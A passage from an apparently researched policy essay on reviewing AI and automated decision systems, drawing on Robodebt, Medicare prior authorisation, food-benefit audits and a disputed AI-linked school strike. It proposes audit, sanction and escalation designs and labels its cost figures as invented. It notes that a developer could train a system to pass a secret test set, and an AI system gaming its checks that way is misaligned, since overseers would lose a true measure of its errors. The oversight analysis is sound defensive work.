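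The royal commission's inquiry also led to 16 people being referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office, a week before the cabinet resigned over the scandal. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for how it handled nationality data.

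### The strike on a school in Minab

A military strike, like an assisted death, cannot be reversed, and the armed forces that carried it out often lead the review. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war on Iran. About 120 children died, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

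The cause is less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, and the officials' account remains unconfirmed.

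AI's role in the strike is disputed. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

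The investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes it as independent, but the Pentagon controls the release of its findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that US lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Secrecy may protect intelligence sources, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the investigation was careful or just reached a convenient conclusion.

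### What AI incident records leave out

Incident records could in principle reveal such failures sooner, but two of the three benefit systems might not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes Robodebt and probably MiDAS. In that case, the Act would not require a provider to report failures in either system, however many people were harmed.

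Where reporting is mandatory, the company responsible usually has to recognise the incident and report it, as under the European and American rules described earlier. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers events such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, so developers would not normally have to report that a model had wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims.

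Public databases are broader but include only cases that become known. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and most of its entries rest on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents there for 2024. One entry may cover a single answer from a chatbot or, as with Robodebt, hundreds of thousands of people, so the total does not measure how many decisions were wrong.

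Medical devices have one of the oldest reporting systems, but it holds little information about AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the reports the FDA had received on about 950 AI devices. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and the researchers judged the system inadequate for assessing safety. The other devices may have worked well, or they may have injured patients without anyone connecting the injuries to the software.

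Even when someone files a report, it may not show whether the AI was involved. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports filed with the FDA about AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might involve the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell.

Neither study estimated how many reports are missing, and there appears to be no reliable 2025 or 2026 figure for AI devices or for AI incidents in general. For software that reads scans, the nearest equivalent to the Dutch death certificate study would be to have independent radiologists reread a random sample of all the scans the software had read and compare their findings with the reported incidents.

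## Designing review for an AI decision system

A body that reviewed AI decisions would face several of the euthanasia committees' problems. It would read files that the decision-maker had largely written, and it would not hear about decisions that nobody recognised as reviewable. It could not tell from a low rate of adverse findings whether the decisions were good or its own members were lenient. The lessons about conflicts of interest and sanctions too severe to use should also apply, because neither is specific to medicine.

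The comparison fails most obviously on volume. Medicare Advantage insurers are private companies that run publicly funded health plans, mainly for older Americans. In 2024 they decided nearly 53 million requests to authorise care in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That is over 4,700 times the number of files the Dutch committees judged in 2025. Software did not make all of those decisions, but insurers are automating this kind of work, and no committee could review that many decisions.

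Software repeats its faults, so when a reviewer finds one wrongful refusal by a program, the same fault may have caused thousands more. A small sample of files is therefore more useful for reviewing a program's decisions than for reviewing doctors' decisions.

People affected by an AI decision can often complain, unlike a patient who has died, but most don't. KFF found that patients and providers appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care medicine, people appealed 18% of these refusals in June 2024 and won 95% of the appeals.

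About 17% of the nursing-facility refusals were overturned. Nobody checked the 82% that went unchallenged, and the appeals are a poor guide to them because people tend to appeal when they have a good case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* adds that an insurer may reverse a refusal to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would lower the insurer's quality rating. Among the largest insurers, Centene reversed 93% of the refusals that people appealed and Kaiser Permanente 40%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. Centene may make worse first decisions or concede more easily.

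Complaining can also be expensive. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states under a Medicare programme called WISeR. A provider whose request is refused can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A clinic that won't risk treating a patient without being paid therefore never appeals. It can ask to discuss the refusal with a clinician, but a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), describes providers waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule the conversation.

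AI decisions are easier to review than doctors' decisions in two ways. A program can file a record of every decision, so reviewers don't have to rely on anyone to report. Reviewers can also rerun the program on the same case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, to see whether the answer changes. They need the same version of the program and the data it had at the time, and many generative models need several runs because their answers vary. If an official made the final decision, the rerun tests only the program's recommendation.

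### A rule for placing the check

The choice between checking before and after depends on how much harm each check prevents and what it costs. For an average decision, prior approval is better when:

p·s·H − c1 − D > p·q·r·H − c2 + B

The left side is the net gain from prior approval, and the right side is the net gain from retrospective review. The values in the table are invented and describe an office that uses AI to end 100,000 people's benefits a year.

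| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| H | Harm from one wrong decision | $10,000 |
| s | Share of wrong decisions caught beforehand | 50% |
| c1 | Cost of checking one decision beforehand | $30 |
| D | Cost of delaying one decision | $20 |
| q | Share of wrong decisions found afterwards | 40% |
| r | Share of the harm that is still repairable | 70% |
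| c2 | Cost of retrospective review per decision | $10 |
| B | Deterrence and learning per decision | Left out at first |

The office makes 2,000 wrong decisions, which would do $20 million of harm if nobody checked them. Prior approval prevents half of this and costs $50 for each of the 100,000 decisions:

$10 million − $5 million = $5 million

Retrospective review finds 40% of the errors and repairs 70% of the harm from those, at a total cost of $1 million:

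$5.6 million − $1 million = $4.6 million

Prior approval is better by $400,000, or $4 per decision. Retrospective review becomes the better choice if the deterrence or learning it produces is worth more than that. The next table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change | Prior approval | Retrospective review, before B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $4.6 million |
| s falls to 20% | −$1 million | $4.6 million |
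| r is zero | $5 million | −$1 million |
| p falls to 0.5% | −$2.5 million | $0.4 million |
| p rises to 17% | $80 million | $46.6 million |

If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, prior approval does more harm than good, because everyone waits and the office pays for a check that misses most errors. A catch rate that low is realistic, since testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

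When no harm can be repaired, as in assisted dying, the only benefits of retrospective review are deterrence and learning. In this example, their value, B, would have to exceed $1 million to cover the cost of the review and $6 million to make it better than prior approval.

The 17% error rate is a real figure from ordinary administration, not from a study of AI. It is the share of decisions to refuse, end or suspend US food benefits that were inaccurate in fiscal year 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. If the other values, which are invented, stay the same, prior approval is better when more than about 1.8% of decisions are wrong. Retrospective review is better below that rate, though below about 0.4% neither check is worthwhile unless B is large. So as a system becomes more accurate, the best time to check every case moves from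 before the decision to after it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which can hide the most serious harms. Losing a benefit might inconvenience one person for a week and cause another to lose their home. An office should therefore apply the rule separately to groups of cases that differ in harm or in how easily it can repair a mistake. It should also add to c1 the harm caused when reviewers overturn correct decisions.

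Delay is easy to underestimate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency in charge of Medicare, told members of Congress that WISeR decisions took between a day and about three days. The Office of Rep. DelBene objected in a letter that this seems to cover only the company's part of the process. The doctor cannot submit a claim until a tracking number arrives, so D should also include that wait.

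The rule also counts deterrence only as a benefit of retrospective review, though officials may also take more care when they expect someone to check their work before a decision takes effect. B should therefore be the difference between the two deterrent effects.

By law, the US Social Security Administration must review at least half of state offices' proposed disability awards before the awards take effect. The agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* covers 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, which cost $74 million including appeals, or about $207 each. The reviews reversed about 5,700 decisions. The agency expects about 3,200 of the reversals to survive appeal and to save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, about $12 for each dollar spent. That estimate excludes any effect of state officials taking more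 care because of the reviews.

The check saves more than it costs even though it changes only 1.6% of decisions, because each lasting reversal saves around $290,000. But the agency expects appeals to overturn more than two in five reversals. Some of those claimants may win with new evidence, but the reviewers may also make many mistakes. These reviews cover only decisions in the claimant's favour, so they protect public money, but someone whom the state wrongly refused still has to appeal.

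### Shavell's four conditions

Economists have long studied similar choices. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, examined when society should control risk by making people pay for the harm they cause (liability) and when it should set safety rules in advance (regulation). He identified four conditions that determine which to use, and each corresponds roughly to part of the placement rule.

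| Condition | Which way it points | In the placement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Regulation, if the authority knows more than those creating the risk | s |
| Ability to pay for the harm | Regulation, if those who cause harm could not pay | r |
| Chance of being sued | Regulation, if injured people rarely sue | q |
| Administrative cost | Liability, because it costs money only when harm occurs | c1 and c2 |

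The match isn't exact, because Shavell cared mainly about incentives. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) argues that insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than lawsuits, which cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability is therefore worth having mainly because it makes people careful. On this view, B is the main reason to check decisions afterwards, and repair is secondary.

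Shavell also explains that dividing the damages by the chance of being held liable keeps the incentive strong when many errors escape notice. If reviewers find 40% of wrong terminations, the operator should pay $10,000 ÷ 0.4 = $25,000 for each one they find. This works only if the operator has the money and feels the loss. A small software company may go bankrupt before it pays in full, and a government department pays with taxpayers' money.

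An AI developer usually knows more about its system than a regulator does, which favours liability. But people often don't know that a program harmed them, so they don't sue, which favours regulation. Legal scholars disagree too. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that rules set in advance can prevent harms that litigation would only compensate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that many harms are unpredictable because they emerge only when people use the system, and that legal and policy scholars have paid comparatively little attention to what should happen after such harms occur.

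Both arguments are compatible with using the two approaches together, which Shavell had already found is often best. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator cannot see how much risk each party creates, so it sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives the more dangerous parties a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability. But liability adds nothing if lawsuits are very rare or the parties have little money.

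### Using both checks

The invented benefits office could also use both checks. If it requires approval before every termination and reviews them all again afterwards, the second check can reduce only the $10 million of harm that the first one missed. This second check saves $2.8 million and costs $1 million.

The office could save more by requiring prior approval for only the riskiest fifth of cases. Suppose those 20,000 cases contain 60% of the errors. Checking them costs $1 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so the office gains $5 million, the same as if it checked every case beforehand, at a fifth of the cost. Reviewing all cases retrospectively then adds $2.9 million to the gain.

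| Design | Net gain, before B |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review only | $4.6 million |
| Prior approval only | $5 million |
| Both checks on every case | $6.8 million |
| Prior approval for the riskiest fifth, retrospective review for all | $7.9 million |

The last result depends on knowing which cases are risky. If the fifth of cases rated riskiest contained only 20% of the errors, as a random fifth would on average, the total would drop to about $5 million.

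These calculations also assume that the second check is as good at finding errors the first one missed as at finding errors in general. That is optimistic, because a misleading file can fool both reviewers. But adding retrospective review to full prior approval is still worthwhile as long as it finds more than about 14% of the remaining errors.

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of human oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can require retraining. This division makes sense because a radiologist who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that errors have doubled since the last update.

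### Recording decisions and counting them again

Retrospective review of an AI system should start with a record that the system files automatically and the office cannot edit. For each termination it should contain:

- the data about the person, as they stood at the time;
- the version of the program and the threshold it applied;
- the program's output;
- what the official saw, how long the file was open and what the official decided;
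- any later appeal or correction.

The record will have gaps if the operator decides which decisions belong in it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law leaves employers to judge whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. The Dutch record of euthanasia has a similar gap because some doctors classify euthanasia as symptom relief.

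Some people also lose out without any decision to record. For humanitarian aid, *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes that a system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. This is a good rule as long as staff reach the end of the queue. If they don't, the people at the bottom get nothing and have no recorded refusal to challenge. Nowak also cites an aid programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile phone data and missed 53% of those it should have reached. The record should therefore include everyone the system ranked, and count anyone still waiting after a deadline as refused.

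A second source is needed to check whether the record is complete, as death certificates are for euthanasia. The benefits office could compare its record with the treasury's list of stopped payments. If payments to 100,000 people stopped and the record contains 92,000 terminations, someone has to explain the other 8,000. Many of those people may have died or found work. A perfect match every year would be suspicious, because it might mean both figures came from the same database.

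### How many files to audit

Auditors can find a common fault by reading a random sample of files. If a fault affects a share f of decisions, the chance that none of n randomly chosen files contains it is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/f, so auditors who read 3/f files have about a 95% chance of reading at least one that contains the fault.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Files to read | People affected among 100,000 |
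|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10 |

The number of files an audit needs to find a fault depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. Three hundred files are enough to find a fault that affects 1% of decisions, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions or ten million. Very rare faults require many more files, and complaints are a better way to find them.

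Auditors may also read a faulty file without recognising the fault. If they recognise it only half the time, they must read twice as many files to find it. A fault may also be rare overall but more common in a small group. If it affects 1% of a minority that makes up 2% of claimants, a simple random audit needs 15,000 files to find it, while an audit of that minority alone needs 300.

Auditors need to review more files to measure the error rate than to find one example of an error. If they find 20 errors in 1,000 files, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%.

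The US food-benefit programme shows that regular audits are practical on a national scale. States review about 50,000 files a year, and the federal agency re-reviews about half of them, according to a news report, FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. The programme separately measures errors in decisions to refuse, end or suspend benefits. In fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of these decisions contained some error, including late or unclear letters, while 17% were inaccurate. In 2024 the state figures for decisions with any error ranged from 18.4% in Idaho to 82.3% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. An audit should report wrong outcomes separately, because these totals can't show whether Georgia wrongly withheld benefits from many more families or mostly sent bad letters.

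The programme also shows how an audit can leave errors unreported. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group critical of the programme's spending, points out that states don't report payment errors of up to $58. In 2013, errors below the threshold then in force made up 38% of misspent benefits. The government published no national payment error rate for 2015 and 2016 because of problems with the data, and suspended reporting in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. An agency under strain is more likely to make mistakes, so it should suspend its audit only as a last resort.

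A fall in the number of errors that auditors find can also mislead. Naito points out that an institution responds only to the errors it detects. If the benefits office makes 2,000 errors and its auditors detect half, they report 1,000. If the auditors become overloaded and detect only a tenth, they report 200, and managers may conclude that the system has improved. Planting errors and counting how many the auditors find would show whether the system had improved or the auditors were missing more. Dutch committees could also use this method.

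### Auditors with no stake in the result

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested whether auditors do better when the companies they inspect don't choose and pay them. Under the usual rules, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

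An AI review body could copy all three changes. Its members should not have built, sold or run the system, and the operator should have no say in who reads which file. If auditors paid by the operator find far fewer errors than outsiders reading the same files, the payment is probably affecting their judgement.

Medicare pays the companies in WISeR a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them an obvious stake in the decisions. CMS promised to audit the companies and hold them to a measure of accuracy. In June 2026 the members of Congress complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data. They asked when it would publish the first audit and how poor a company's results must be before CMS drops it.

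The reliability of an accuracy score also depends on who calculates it. In Medicare's review of home health claims, the contractors had an official accuracy rate of 100% in fiscal year 2023, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. Yet 35.4% of claims were overturned at the first level of appeal. Both figures could be right if providers supplied missing documents on appeal, but an independent reviewer should read a sample of those cases to check.

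Several authors have proposed outside audits of AI, as the Robodebt royal commission suggested for automated decisions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) draws on financial, environmental and health regulation to recommend a national system for reporting incidents and a board to oversee the auditors. It warns that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account.

Caputo proposes that US courts defer to agencies whose AI has been properly audited. This would reward agencies for testing their systems, which few rules now do. But an agency that commissions its own audit has a stake in the result. Deference would also make it harder for a person whose case is an exception to challenge a wrong decision.

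Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue more generally, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, that without clear standards for what auditors must examine and who may do it, an audit can make a harmful system look respectable. New York's experience supports them, since the city required audits but let employers decide whether they needed one. These criticisms are good reasons to give auditors access, standards and independence, but weaker reasons to have no audits, because then only the operator would assess the system.

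### Sanctions up to switching the system off

A review body should be able to respond in proportion to what it finds, as Ontario's coroner can. For an AI system, the steps could be:

1. correct the case and explain the error to the operator;
2. require the operator to find and reopen every case with the same fault;
3. fine the operator, or make it pay for the review;
4. require prior approval for the affected type of case;
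5. suspend the system until the operator has fixed it;
6. withdraw permission to use it.

The second step matters most for software. Robodebt continued in part because each ruling settled only one person's debt. If reviewers correct 50 cases with the same cause and nobody searches for the rest, the sanctions aren't working.

US states that make too many errors in paying food benefits will soon face a graded financial penalty. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states whose payment error rate reaches 6% must submit a plan to correct it. In most cases from as early as October 2027, they must also pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, depending on the rate. A graded penalty is easier to impose than a single severe one, but reaching 6% still takes a state from paying nothing to paying millions. States near that threshold therefore have a strong reason to overlook errors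 in the files they review themselves, which makes the second, federal review more important.

The penalty also depends only on the payment error rate, which covers households that receive benefits. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing doubtful applicants, because wrongful refusals are counted in a separate statistic. Sanctions for an AI system should cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, or its operator will probably reduce one by increasing the other.

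A regulator can suspend a faulty AI system without ending anyone's career, so it should find it easier to act than a Dutch committee reviewing a doctor does. But suspension is a credible threat only if the office can work without the system. If the system terminates benefits, payments could continue during the suspension. An office that uses AI to approve new benefits would need an older version or enough trained staff, and should practise the changeover. A regulator that keeps finding serious faults but never suspends a system may be afraid of the consequences.

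### Rerunning the same cases after every change

The most direct way to test an AI system for criteria drift is for the review body to run it on a fixed set of past cases before and after every change to the model or its threshold. Because the cases stay the same, any difference in the results beyond chance comes from the system.

Suppose the set contains 2,000 cases. The old version would terminate 400 people's benefits and the new one 430. The new version may have added 80 terminations and dropped 50 others, in which case 130 people would get a different result even though the total rose by only 30. Reviewers should read those 130 files. If the model's answers vary from run to run, reviewers should first run the old version twice to see how many results differ by chance.

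A reference set could also help define which updates need the new public procedure that Caputo proposes. For example, the law could require it when more than 1% of results change, or when most of the changes affect one group.

The test set should include clear cases, borderline cases and old refusals. People may dispute which answers are correct, since past officials made mistakes too. Nowak avoids this problem by inventing a population and fixing the correct answers before training his model, which then passed all 16 of his tests. He stresses that nothing has yet been trained on real data. Invented cases can be used to test whether a system recovers a known rule, but real cases are needed to test how it handles the incomplete and contradictory files that people submit.

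A developer who has the test set can train a system to do well on it, so the review body should keep part of it secret. It should also replace some cases every year while keeping enough old ones for comparison. If a system always passes while successful appeals increase, it has probably learned the test cases or is receiving new kinds of case. It is also a bad sign if someone changes the "correct" answers to match those of the latest version of the system. If the answers change because the law has changed, the body should keep both the old and new answers, with the date of the change.

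The same cases can test the human reviewers. If the system's answers stay the same but reviewers accept more of them each year, the reviewers' standard has shifted.

### When to move the check forward

A review body should decide in advance what would make it switch from retrospective review to prior approval. Otherwise the operator will argue about the threshold after a bad result, when the operator has the most to lose.

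Medicare already adjusts its checks to past results. Under CMS's *Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services (RCD)*, home health agencies in six states choose whether reviewers check their claims before submission or after payment. An agency that reaches a 90% approval rate over six months can choose to have only a small sample of its claims reviewed. The programme extends to California in January 2027. Since June 2026, WISeR has similarly let providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% skip its checks for a year, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

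A 90% target can be easy to reach by luck when few claims are reviewed, and the home health programme accepts as few as ten. An agency with 80% of its claims in order would still have a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. A larger minimum would reduce this risk, as would continued sampling of exempt agencies. The approval rate also depends on the reviewers, so lenient ones would exempt agencies that still needed checking.

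For the invented benefits office, prior approval of every case becomes the better choice when more than about 1.8% of decisions are wrong. If an audit of 1,000 files finds 20 errors, the true rate could be above or below 1.8%, but near that rate both designs are about equally good. The body could require prior approval once an audit finds about 28 errors, when the true rate is very probably above 1.8%, and keep requiring it until an audit finds nine or fewer. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the office from switching back and forth because of chance.

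Where mistakes are irreversible, the system should start under prior approval and leave it only when audits show a low enough error rate. That rate should also be lower than it would be for reversible mistakes, because these mistakes cannot be undone after retrospective review finds them.

Some events should trigger a requirement for prior approval immediately, rather than at the next audit. They include a large change in the results on the reference set, a sudden rise in successful appeals with the same cause, and an unexplained gap between the record and the second count. This requirement can be limited to the affected cases to minimize delay for everyone else.

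The office also needs enough people to carry out the order. If each file takes 20 minutes, 100,000 terminations a year require about 22 full-time reviewers. An office that has sent its experienced staff away because the system worked well can't recruit and train 22 people in a week. It will be tempted to raise the threshold or to approve files unread. The rules should therefore require terminations to wait, and payments to continue, until someone has properly checked the file.
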